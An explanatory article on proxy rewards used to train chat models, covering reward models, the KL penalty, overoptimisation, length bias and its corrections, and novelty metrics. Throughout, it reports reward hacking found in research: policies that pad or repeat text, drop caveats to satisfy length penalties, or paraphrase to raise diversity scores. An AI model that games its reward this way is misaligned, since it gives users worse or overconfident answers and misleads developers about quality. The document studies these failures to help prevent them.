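# Proxy Rewards for Chat Models: How Response Quality Is Measured and What Goes Wrong When the Measure Is Optimised

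## What a reward stands for in training a chat model

A chat model is a language model that answers people in conversation, as ChatGPT and Claude do. Developers first train a neural network to predict the next word of a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on sample conversations so that it answers a request instead of continuing it, and then improve the answers by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The reward has to be a number that a computer can produce many thousands of times in a training run. Developers want good answers, but nobody can write a program that computes whether an answer is good.

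Developers train chat models on a proxy reward, a computable score that stands in for the quality they actually want. The proxy might be the length of the answer, the chance that a user clicks a thumbs-up, or a grade from another model. A gold reward is the best available measure of that quality, such as the verdicts of careful human readers or of a much larger grading model. Developers keep it out of training and use it to check the proxy. Lambert observes in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook, that there is no universally good reward function for chatbots. The whole method relies on proxies for that reason.

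### The training loop

A round of training begins with a prompt from a stored collection, such as a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible answer. The policy generates several answers, called rollouts, by sampling from these probabilities. A program or a second model scores each rollout. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring rollouts more probable, and the next round samples from the adjusted policy.

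Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of a text that somebody has supplied. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the reinforcement update follows the same gradient, except that the model generates the text itself and the reward weights each response.

Raw scores make poor weights, though. If every answer to a prompt scores between 7 and 9, training reinforces them all by similar amounts, and the differences between them have little effect. Group normalisation compares each answer with the others for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average score and usually dividing by the spread. A score of 7 then makes an answer more likely if the others scored 5, and less likely if they scored 9. Shao and colleagues introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and pointed out that it suits reward models, which themselves learn from comparisons between answers to the same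 question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same weight, and that developers usually sample far more answers per prompt than under older methods. A reward signal that is equal for all the answers to a prompt has no effect on training, however large it is.

The best-known application to chat is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked the model's outputs, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the reward model scored new answers, and the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm used the scores to update the policy. PPO compares each score with the expected score, which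 an extra network estimates. Each episode consisted of one customer prompt, one response and one score.

### The objective

In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here x is a prompt from the collection D, and y is an answer sampled from the policy π<sub>θ</sub>, where θ is the network's weights, the only thing that training changes. The reward for answer y to prompt x is r(x, y), and 𝔼 means an average. π<sub>ref</sub> is a fixed reference model, normally a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference's, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence.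 The whole second term is called the KL penalty.

To estimate the divergence, developers sample answers from the policy, take the logarithm of each answer's probability under the policy, subtract the logarithm of its probability under the reference, and average the differences. If an answer is four times as probable under the policy as under the reference, the log-ratio is ln 4, about 1.39, and at β = 0.05 the penalty for that answer is about 0.07 points of reward.

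Lambert derives the best possible policy under this objective in *Lecture 10* of his course. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and one scores a single point higher. At β = 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other. At β = 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Judging how tightly the penalty constrains the policy therefore requires knowing both β and how far apart the rewards are.

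Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty on the policy's movement to reduce overoptimisation of the reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model was fitted. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted it from the reward token by token, while Shao and colleagues put it directly in the training loss. Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty, as do the recipes for the tool-using models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He connects its shrinking role to the use of rewards from automatic checks, which are much less prone to overoptimisation than reward models are. That reasoning does not apply to a chat model with a learned reward.

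### Why conversation has no answer key

In mathematics, r can come from a program that extracts the final result from the response, compares it with the stored correct answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents this rule alongside the reward-model objective above and notes that it works only for prompts with a reference answer. Even this check is a proxy, because a correct solution in an unexpected format can score zero, a brittleness that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of. For code, the usual check runs the program against a set of tests. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that failing a test is good evidence that a program is wrong, while passing the public tests is weaker evidence that it is right.

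Still, the gap is narrow, and a program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same score every time, and cannot be swayed by flattery. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore advises developers to make a task checkable whenever they can, but concedes that open-ended helpfulness mostly cannot be checked this way.

In *Lecture 8*, Lambert shows two responses to a request for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Comparing them with a stored answer could not settle the question. Parts of such a request can sometimes be checked. If the user also wants every sentence to begin with the letter g, simple code can verify that, but a dreadful poem can still pass. For tasks with subjective criteria, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists the remaining sources of reward as learned preference models, human feedback, and annotations by language models.

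### Fitting a reward model to preferences

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. It is usually a language model with its final layer replaced so that it outputs one number for a prompt and answer instead of predicting the next word. Developers train it on people's choices between two answers because people are inconsistent when they mark answers out of ten, and because picking the better of two answers is much easier than writing a good one.

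The link from pairs to scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden strength, and that a judge picks an answer with a probability equal to its share of the pair's total strength. If the strength is e raised to the power of the score, the probability that the judge picks y<sub>c</sub> (the chosen answer) over y<sub>r</sub> (the rejected one) is

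$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

and the loss that training reduces is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r(x, y<sub>c</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>r</sub>)).

Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example pair of answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Answer A explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B mentions light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks A. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an untrained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The difference is −0.5, the model's probability for the annotator's choice is 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's. When the scores reach 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, the probability is 0.88, and the loss is 0.13.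 The push on the scores weakens during training because its size equals the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, which falls from 0.62 to 0.12.

The Bradley–Terry form uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues had to shift their model's scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A high score also doesn't mean that an answer is right. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen answer only had to beat the alternatives on the screen, all of which may have been wrong. Ouyang and colleagues showed contractors between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that stuck because it worked in early systems.

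### Where the proxy and the user's interest part

Between the reward in the objective and the good of the person typing there are three separate gaps, and they call for different repairs.

One gap lies between the user's interest and what the developer measures. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor could misread what the user had intended. People also choose answers that only look right. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, recall an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to position itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. Tastes also shift. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects lists the familiarity effect, by which people come to like what they see often, among the reasons every measurement of preference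 contains error. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not narrow this gap.

Even if the annotators' choices were perfect, a reward model would still predict them imperfectly, because it has limited capacity and learns from a limited number of examples. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The expected gold reward then rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) for each one-point rise in the proxy. If the noise and the gold reward have equal variance, an answer with a proxy score two points above average has an expected gold reward one point above average. Selecting more strictly for high proxy scores still improves the answers, but only half as fast as the scores suggest. Better reward models and more comparisons narrow this gap.

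The most damaging gap is between the data developers used to fit the proxy and the answers the policy later produces in training. Gao and colleagues illustrate it with length. Suppose the longer answer was always the better one in the original comparisons. The reward model then scores length itself, and the policy's answers grow longer than any in the comparisons. At that point extra words no longer improve the answers, but the score keeps rising. One defence is the KL penalty. Another is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues say this process can be repeated indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from the model before reinforcement learning.

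A signal that needs no learned predictor, such as a token count, has no prediction error. That makes it attractive, but it is little evidence that the signal is a good reward. The count may have little to do with the user's interest, and any relation it had to quality in old answers may not hold in new ones.

### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Both describe a correlation that held until people acted on it. A proxy may track quality well among ordinary answers, but training selects for everything that raises the proxy, including changes that don't improve the answer.

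Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward stalls or falls. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a stricter definition, under which raising the proxy must lower the true reward. The looser definition is more useful to someone running the training, because the proxy has already stopped measuring progress when the gold reward stalls. Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* that an overoptimised policy does better on the proxy even on new prompts, but these gains no longer bring it closer to the goal.

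Whether a run counts as overoptimised also depends on the choice of gold reward. In the theory of Aouad and colleagues, the gold reward encodes human preferences and nobody observes it. To plot how the gold reward rises and falls, Gao and colleagues had to use a large reward model in place of human judges. As they acknowledge, this set-up misses any mismatch between the judges' labels and what people actually intend, so a policy can pass such a check and still serve its users badly.

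### The signals available

Six families of signal can supply the reward for a chat model. In practice, they differ in what someone must collect beforehand. Users don't read rollouts during ordinary training, so a signal based on user behaviour (asking for a new answer, closing the tab, typing an angry message) needs either a model that predicts the behaviour or a simulated user. Grades from a language model need neither. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) distinguishes three ways to grade with a language model, which are scoring an answer alone, scoring it against a reference answer, and scoring several candidates together.

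| Signal family | Quality it stands for | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Text features: length, repetition, overlap with the prompt | Concision, readability, relevance | The prompt and the answer; for some features a reference text |
| Novelty: distance from a stated comparison set | Originality | The comparison set, such as earlier answers or a reference model's usual output, and a measure of distance |
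| Interaction cost: turns, tokens, the user's time | Getting the result with little effort | Whole conversations, with counts and timestamps |
| Friction: events that slow the user's progress | A conversation that moves towards the user's goal | Whole conversations in which people or a detector have marked the events |
| User reactions: ratings, repeated requests for an answer, return visits | Satisfaction and usefulness | Logs from real users, and a model that predicts reactions to new answers |
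| Model grades: a reward model or a language model acting as judge | Overall quality, including style | Human comparisons for a reward model; written criteria, and sometimes a reference answer, for a judge |

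## Scoring length, repetition and relevance from the text

The simplest proxy rewards need little more than the prompt and the answer. A program counts the words, checks how often phrases recur, and estimates whether the answer stays on the topic of the question. This requires no human ratings, and a developer can work out from the formula which answers will score well. That is almost impossible with a reward model of several billion weights. Researchers wrote such formulas for chatbots before reward models became common, and those early formulas failed in ways that still occur.

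### Dialogue rewards in 2016

A typical research chatbot of the mid-2010s learned from film subtitles to predict the next line of a conversation. It often answered "I don't know", because that line is common in the data and fits almost any question. Two copies talking to each other could get stuck repeating "See you later". In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016) tried to fix both problems using reinforcement learning with a reward made of three formulas.

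Ease of answering is high when an utterance makes a dull reply unlikely. The team listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary dialogue model to compute the probability p that each would follow the utterance a:

$$r_1=-\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s\mid a)$$

S is the list, N<sub>S</sub> is the number of replies on it, and N<sub>s</sub> is the number of tokens in reply s.

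Information flow is low when a speaker repeats itself. The dialogue model turns each utterance into a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. The formula compares the vector of a speaker's new utterance with that of the same speaker's previous one:

$$r_2=-\log\cos(h_{\text{previous}},h_{\text{new}})$$

A near copy with a cosine of 0.9 earns 0.11, while an utterance with a cosine of 0.1 earns 2.30.

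Semantic coherence is there to keep the other two formulas from favouring nonsense. If c stands for the last two turns of the conversation and q for the latest of them, then

$$r_3=\frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a\mid c)+\frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q\mid a)$$

The first term is high when the utterance is a likely continuation. The second comes from a model trained in reverse, and is high when the preceding line is easy to guess from the utterance. "I don't know" scores well on the first term and badly on the second, because it could follow anything. The total reward was 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃.

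Human judges compared the trained chatbot with one that used only the coherence formula to choose among candidate replies. In five-turn conversations between two copies of the same chatbot, they preferred the trained chatbot 72% of the time and the other 12%. They also found its single replies easier to answer, by 52% to 23%, but preferred them for general quality by only 40% to 36%. The gain was therefore almost entirely in keeping the conversation going, which the formulas were designed to do.

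The failures also follow from the formulas. Information flow compares only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so two chatbots could alternate between asking each other's name and age indefinitely with little penalty. The model sometimes wandered to a less relevant topic, an easy way to lower the similarity between turns. It also tended to end on a question ("I'm 16, why are you asking?"). Li and colleagues concluded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from real people would be better.

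The first half of the coherence formula is risky by itself because it rewards predictable text. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a direct test on a modern model. The main reward came from automatic checks that an answer followed its instructions, and any answer that earned some reward from the checks also got a bonus for its average token probability under a fixed reference model. The average log-probability rose from −1.50 to −0.68, which means the probability of a typical token rose from roughly 0.22 to 0.51. The answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, the share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 0.713 to 0.177, and the quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so each repetition raised the average log-probability.

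### A reward made of counts and similarities

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, asked how much of a modern reward model they could replace with formulas this simple. They started with length and added one feature at a time, checking whether a gold reward rose along with the formula during training. For a prompt x, an answer ŷ and a stored reference answer y, the features are

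$$\mathrm{LI}=\frac{\text{words in }\hat y}{100},\qquad \mathrm{RP}=\frac{\text{unique trigrams in }\hat y}{\text{trigrams in }\hat y},\qquad \mathrm{QR}=M(x)\cdot M(\hat y),\qquad \mathrm{AR}=M(y)\cdot M(\hat y)$$

LI is the length incentive. RP, the repetition penalty, uses trigrams (runs of three consecutive words) to measure repetition within one answer, not how much several answers differ. M is Contriever, an embedding model that search systems use to match questions with documents. It maps texts on similar topics to similar vectors, and the dot product of two vectors measures their similarity. QR therefore estimates the answer's relevance to the question, and AR estimates its closeness to the reference answer.

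A 100-word answer in which no trigram occurs twice has 98 trigrams and scores 1.00 for length and 1.00 for uniqueness, giving a product of 1.00. Repeating the whole answer once doubles the length score to 2.00. The 200 words contain 198 trigrams, of which 100 are different (the original 98 and two that straddle the join), so uniqueness drops to 0.505 and the product is about 1.01. Ten copies score 1.00. The product is always very nearly the number of different trigrams divided by 100, so copying the answer barely changes it. New text raises the product even if it is irrelevant. Adding 100 words on another subject to the original answer, without repeating a trigram, gives a score of 2.00.

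The relevance term reduces the gain from that padding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the question, for a total of 0.80. The padded answer has twice the length score, so it scores higher than the original if its similarity stays above 0.4. It scores 0.60 at a similarity of 0.3 and 1.00 at 0.5. If the padding stays on the subject, the similarity remains 0.8 and the answer scores 1.60, even if the padding only rewords the original answer.

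Relevance doesn't measure truth either. A false answer can be about the same thing as a true one, so its embedding can be just as close to the question's. One of Kim and Seo's sample answers responds to a question about why people eat turkey at Thanksgiving. The model trained on their complete reward wrote that turkeys are believed to have migrated to the New World in great numbers, but turkeys are native to the Americas. The sentence is fluent, unrepetitive and on topic, so none of the features should lower its score.

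Rewarding length makes little sense for a question with a short, definite answer, such as how many films there are in the *Fast and Furious* series. The complete reward therefore has two branches:

$$R=\begin{cases}\mathrm{LI}\cdot\mathrm{RP}\cdot\mathrm{QR} & \text{if the question is open-ended}\\[2pt] \mathrm{RP}\cdot F(\mathrm{AR}) & \text{if it is closed}\end{cases}$$

F rescales the similarity to the reference answer so that it covers the same range as the length score. GPT-4 sorted the questions into the two types, and the researchers agreed with about 83% of its decisions in a sample of 100. Only the closed branch of the reward compares the response with a correct answer, and the comparison is imprecise because two sentences that differ in one number can have very similar embeddings.

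### What happened when the formulas were optimised

In the main experiment, Kim and Seo fine-tuned Llama-2 7B, a Meta model with seven billion weights, on 161,000 preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a public set of conversations with human preference labels. They then ran PPO for up to 5,000 steps on about 21,500 prompts from the same source. The gold reward model was Starling-RM-34B, which has 34 billion weights. Every 500 steps they scored the policy's answers to 805 test prompts with both the formula and the gold model, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two series. This statistic compares only rank order, and is 1 if the two scores always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

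The table gives the results for each reward. The last column comes from parallel runs on another dataset, AlpacaFarm, and shows how well the policy still did on 119 unfamiliar language tasks, scored by word overlap with reference answers.

| Reward used in training | Spearman correlation with gold | Mean answer length (tokens) | Sentences on topic | Score on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model only) | – | 126 | 85.9% | 34.9 |
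| Length | −0.66 | 351 | 76.5% | 7.4 |
| Length × uniqueness | 0.05 | 285 | 81.6% | 13.1 |
| Length × uniqueness × relevance | 0.86 | 305 | 84.8% | 22.6 |
| Complete reward with two branches | 0.99 | 243 | 85.1% | 34.9 |
| The gold reward model itself | – | 220 | 85.3% | 17.3 |

Rewarding length alone clearly led to overoptimisation. The gold reward rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell for the rest of the run, while the answers kept getting longer. A developer who stopped at step 1,000 would have reported a success. Adding the uniqueness term reduced the overoptimisation, and adding relevance made the correlation strongly positive, although rewarding relevance alone failed in much the same way as rewarding length alone. Answers were also longer with relevance added (305 tokens against 285), as one would expect if on-topic padding still raises the reward.

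Branching helped most on the other tasks, many of which call for a short, constrained answer. Asked for three antonyms of the made-up word "laureating", the policy without branching produced a long list that included "honoring" and "praising", while the policy with branching gave only three words. Assigning the question types at random lowered the score on the other tasks from 34.9 to 28.4, so sorting the questions by type mattered. Kim and Seo also tried adding the features instead of multiplying them, which gave longer answers and slightly worse results.

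The figure of 0.99 rests on about ten checkpoints and shows only that both scores went up together. On a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the better of two answers, training on the complete reward raised the win rate over a fixed older model from 15.9% to 23.4%, while training directly on the gold model raised it to 29.1%. The gold standard was a model, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, and it was trained on other models' preferences. Training directly on it halved the score on other tasks (last row of the table).

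A reward's accuracy on stored pairs is a poor guide to what it will do in training. On RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward picks the better of two answers, the complete formula was right 59.5% of the time, against 70.6% for UltraRM-13B, a reward model trained on human and AI feedback. But in the AlpacaFarm runs, the policy trained on the formula beat the one trained on UltraRM-13B, both in win rate (37.2% to 34.1%) and on the other tasks (34.9 to 28.8). Kim and Seo limit their claims to general helpfulness and exclude safety and reasoning. With a 13-billion-weight policy, the gains levelled off after about 2,000 steps.

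### Length bias in preference data

A reward model may score answers partly by length even if its developer never wrote a length formula. Length bias is the tendency of a reward model to score longer answers higher when the extra length adds nothing. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as a preference for longer or shorter answers regardless of quality, and separates it from verbosity bias, a preference for needless detail or repetition.

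In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) established how much length matters. They trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets, then sorted the answers into 20-token bands and measured the gain in reward within each band to see how much remained between answers of similar length. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, the mean answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens and the reward rose by 0.82. Only 0.02 of that rise, about 2%, came from better scores at the same length. The share was 27% on synthetic conversations and 53% on technical questions from StackExchange, where the answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to grow.

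Singhal and colleagues then dropped the reward model and rewarded length directly, with the formula 1 − |length/L − 1|, where L is a target length. On WebGPT, this policy beat the fine-tuned starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO with a learned reward. On the synthetic conversations, it won 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary PPO. Language models simulating human annotators judged the responses, and the researchers warn that these judges may also favour longer responses.

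Kim and Seo's length reward ended in collapse instead, but they used a different reward and trained for longer. Their reward, words divided by 100, has no ceiling, whereas the formula with a target peaks at L and then declines. They also point out that the earlier experiments stopped after at most 400 steps, well before length stopped helping in their own. The KL penalty helped in the earlier experiments too. When Singhal and colleagues removed it, the length-only win rate fell from 64% to 51% on the synthetic conversations, probably because the penalty discourages the strange, repetitive text that is the easiest way to reach a given length.

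The bias towards length begins in the human comparisons used to train reward models. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), drawing on Singhal and colleagues, reports that annotators chose the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Reward models amplify this mild imbalance, and on WebGPT the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by length, the correlation fell to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human choices also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is barely above chance and suggests that most of what the original model had learned about human preference was which answer was longer.

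Longer answers can be better because they have room for more information, so a correction that removes all influence of length may also remove some of the reward for quality. But *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers in comparisons on clinical questions were systematically longer, even when they were no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

Newer reward models are still biased by length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that preference models chose the more verbose answer 60.1% of the time and the more structured one, with lists and headings, 89.5% of the time. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of the length bias now depends on the model. They had a language model pad correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477 without changing the result. Five reward models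 then scored both versions against an incorrect solution of about 184 words. An older model did no better than chance when the correct solution was concise, but picked it at a high rate once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, did better with the concise version and sometimes scored a short incorrect solution above a long correct one. Developers therefore have to measure the length bias in a particular model before choosing a correction.

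### Correcting for length

The obvious way to correct for length is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. Singhal and colleagues tried a length penalty, and on two of their three datasets the policy stopped improving. On the third, the answers shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but they lost to ordinary PPO's answers 56% of the time.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) examined what else changes when a length penalty appears to work. The researchers trained a three-billion-weight Llama model with group normalisation and a recent reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. As λ rose from 0 to 8, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. But accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the fact itself, dropped from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose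 from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a less reliable indicator of whether they were right. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

A likely explanation is that the policy drops its caveats. At λ = 8, the length penalty deducts 0.48 points for a six-token phrase of doubt, and reward models already tend to score doubt badly. Fein and colleagues found that the accuracy of their five reward models fell by 22.6 points on average when the correct answer opened with "I'm not entirely sure".

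Other corrections try to separate length from content before training starts. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) rewrite answers so that only one of the two changes. To test a pair, they rewrite each answer several times at a different length with the same content, and check whether the reward model's choice reverses. If it reverses in more than half the comparisons, they treat the original preference as length-driven and add a corrected pair to the training data. They also add pairs of equal length in which one answer has worse content. The policy trained on the result writes more concisely. The method depends on careful rewriting, because an edit that cut a useful qualification along with the filler would train the reward model to treat the qualification as worthless. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also uses rewritten pairs and reports modest gains,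 with a 6.9% reduction in the average mismatch between models and people. *Patterning in Practice* reweights existing pairs instead of adding new ones.

Researchers can also correct a reward model after it has been trained. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations over long correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p that represents length. They then subtract the component along p from each new activation h, giving h − (p·h)p, before the model computes its score. In the older model, this cut the correlation between reward and length from 0.611 to 0.067. In a newer model that had penalised length, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305, which is the right direction for correcting that fault. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time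 Intervention* (2026) also intervenes at scoring time, and extends the correction to paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type.

A third place to control length is the policy update. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses only the quality score to decide which answers in a group become more likely. It then adds a bonus for answers that are both shorter and better than the group's average, so a short bad answer gets no bonus. NVIDIA used a related scheme for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, with a quality condition on the bonus for conciseness. Making the bonus conditional on quality is safer than a fixed penalty per token, but it still depends on the quality score, and if that score penalises expressions of doubt, a short overconfident answer can qualify for the bonus.

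The overall correlation between reward and length can be a misleading test of any of these corrections. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested a published method that had cut the average correlation across a pool of prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. They found that, after the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers to the same prompt, and in three of them this bias was larger than the one the method was meant to remove. The correlation within a prompt is what matters in training with group normalisation. The activation method of Fein and colleagues did better on that measure, reducing the average size of the correlation from 0.10 to 0.04, but the two papers share most of their authors, so an independent test would be useful.

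Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none reported enough to show it had removed one bias without creating another. They advise using the corrected reward in a short training run, or to pick the best of many sampled answers, and then measuring correctness, expressed confidence and sycophancy as well as length.

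## Measuring novelty and diversity

Novelty is how much an answer differs from a stated comparison set, so a program can't measure it from the answer alone, as it can with length. Diversity is how much several answers to the same prompt differ from one another. To measure novelty, a developer has to choose the comparison set before the formula for distance, because the set determines what training pushes the policy away from.

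### Different from what

The comparison set that takes the least extra compute is the other rollouts for the same prompt, since group normalisation already needs them. A reward based on them encourages the policy to vary its answers, and an answer loses its bonus as it becomes common. But eight different clichés can score as well as eight original ideas, because the reward only measures how much the rollouts differ from each other.

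The program can also compare new answers with those from earlier in training. It stores a vector for each answer to a prompt and gives a new answer a large bonus only if its vector is far from all the stored ones. This adds little unless prompts repeat during training.

*Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) defines deviation as the distance from a frozen reference model's answers. Freezing the model keeps the comparison fixed. Deviation exposes the reference model's own clichés, but a policy that gives the same new answer every time still scores well, so a developer who wants variety has to measure diversity too.

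Comparing responses with human writing comes closest to measuring what people usually mean by originality, but it requires collecting many people's answers to the same prompt. Albalak and colleagues borrow the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas new to whoever produced them and ideas new in human history. They measure only novelty to the model, because checking an idea against all of history is nearly impossible.

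### From shared words to shared meaning

Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers divided by the total number of such sequences. (Kim and Seo's uniqueness term applies the same ratio within one answer.) Suppose a user asks for a holiday destination. "Go to Lisbon for the food" and "Go to Tirana for the food" contain ten two-word sequences, seven of them different, so distinct-2 is 0.7. Pairing the first answer with "Portugal's capital has wonderful restaurants" gives 1.0 because no two-word sequence repeats, although both answers recommend the same city.

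Self-BLEU has the same weakness. It uses BLEU, a machine-translation score, to measure how many runs of one to four words two answers share, then averages the scores over all pairs. A low average counts as high diversity, so a policy can improve it by paraphrasing the same answer.

Embedding distance catches more paraphrases because it compares vectors that represent meaning. For answer i in a group of G answers with vectors e, the usual score is

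$$D_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\big)$$

These distances are hard to interpret because any two answers to the same prompt are fairly close. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of repetition within and between more than 70 models, used a cosine similarity of 0.8 as a threshold for convergence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested that threshold on pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same prompt. The pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Answers to unrelated prompts had a median of about 0.11. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) adds that the same similarity can mean different things under different embedding models. Developers therefore need a baseline from their own embedding model and prompts before they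 can judge whether a similarity of 0.75 is high.

Surprise measures novelty against a frozen model without comparing any two answers. The simplest version averages the loss (the negative log-probability) of every token in the answer. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, average only the k largest losses:

$$s(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{t\in\text{top }k}-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),\qquad k=100$$

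The answers were about 25,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens were predictable, so the average surprise per token hardly varied between rollouts. Averaging over only the 100 most surprising tokens made the variation 10 to 15 times larger. But surprise does not measure quality. A random string of characters is more surprising than almost any original idea, and a misspelling or a sudden change of language also raises the score.

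A learned partition comes closest to measuring whether a second answer adds anything to the first for a user. *NOVELTYBENCH* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. A program then takes a model's answers one at a time, uses the classifier to compare each with a random member of every existing class, and starts a new class if none matches. The score is the number of classes. The classifier agreed with people on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs. When it mistakes a paraphrase for a new idea, the score rises by one, just as it would for a real new idea.

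Averaging over pairs can also hide duplicates, whatever the distance. A determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets of dissimilar items, gives a score for the whole set:

$$\log\det(I+\alpha K)$$

The determinant score is log det(I + αK), where K is the table of cosine similarities between all pairs of answers, I is the identity matrix, and α is a scaling constant. A set of four answers might contain two pairs of exact copies, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs. In another set of four, each answer might have a similarity of 1/3 to every other. Both sets have an average distance of 0.67, but with α = 1 the determinant score is 2.20 for the copies and 2.63 for the four different answers. The score still depends on the embedding model, and a developer who uses it as a reward has to work out how much each answer contributed to it.

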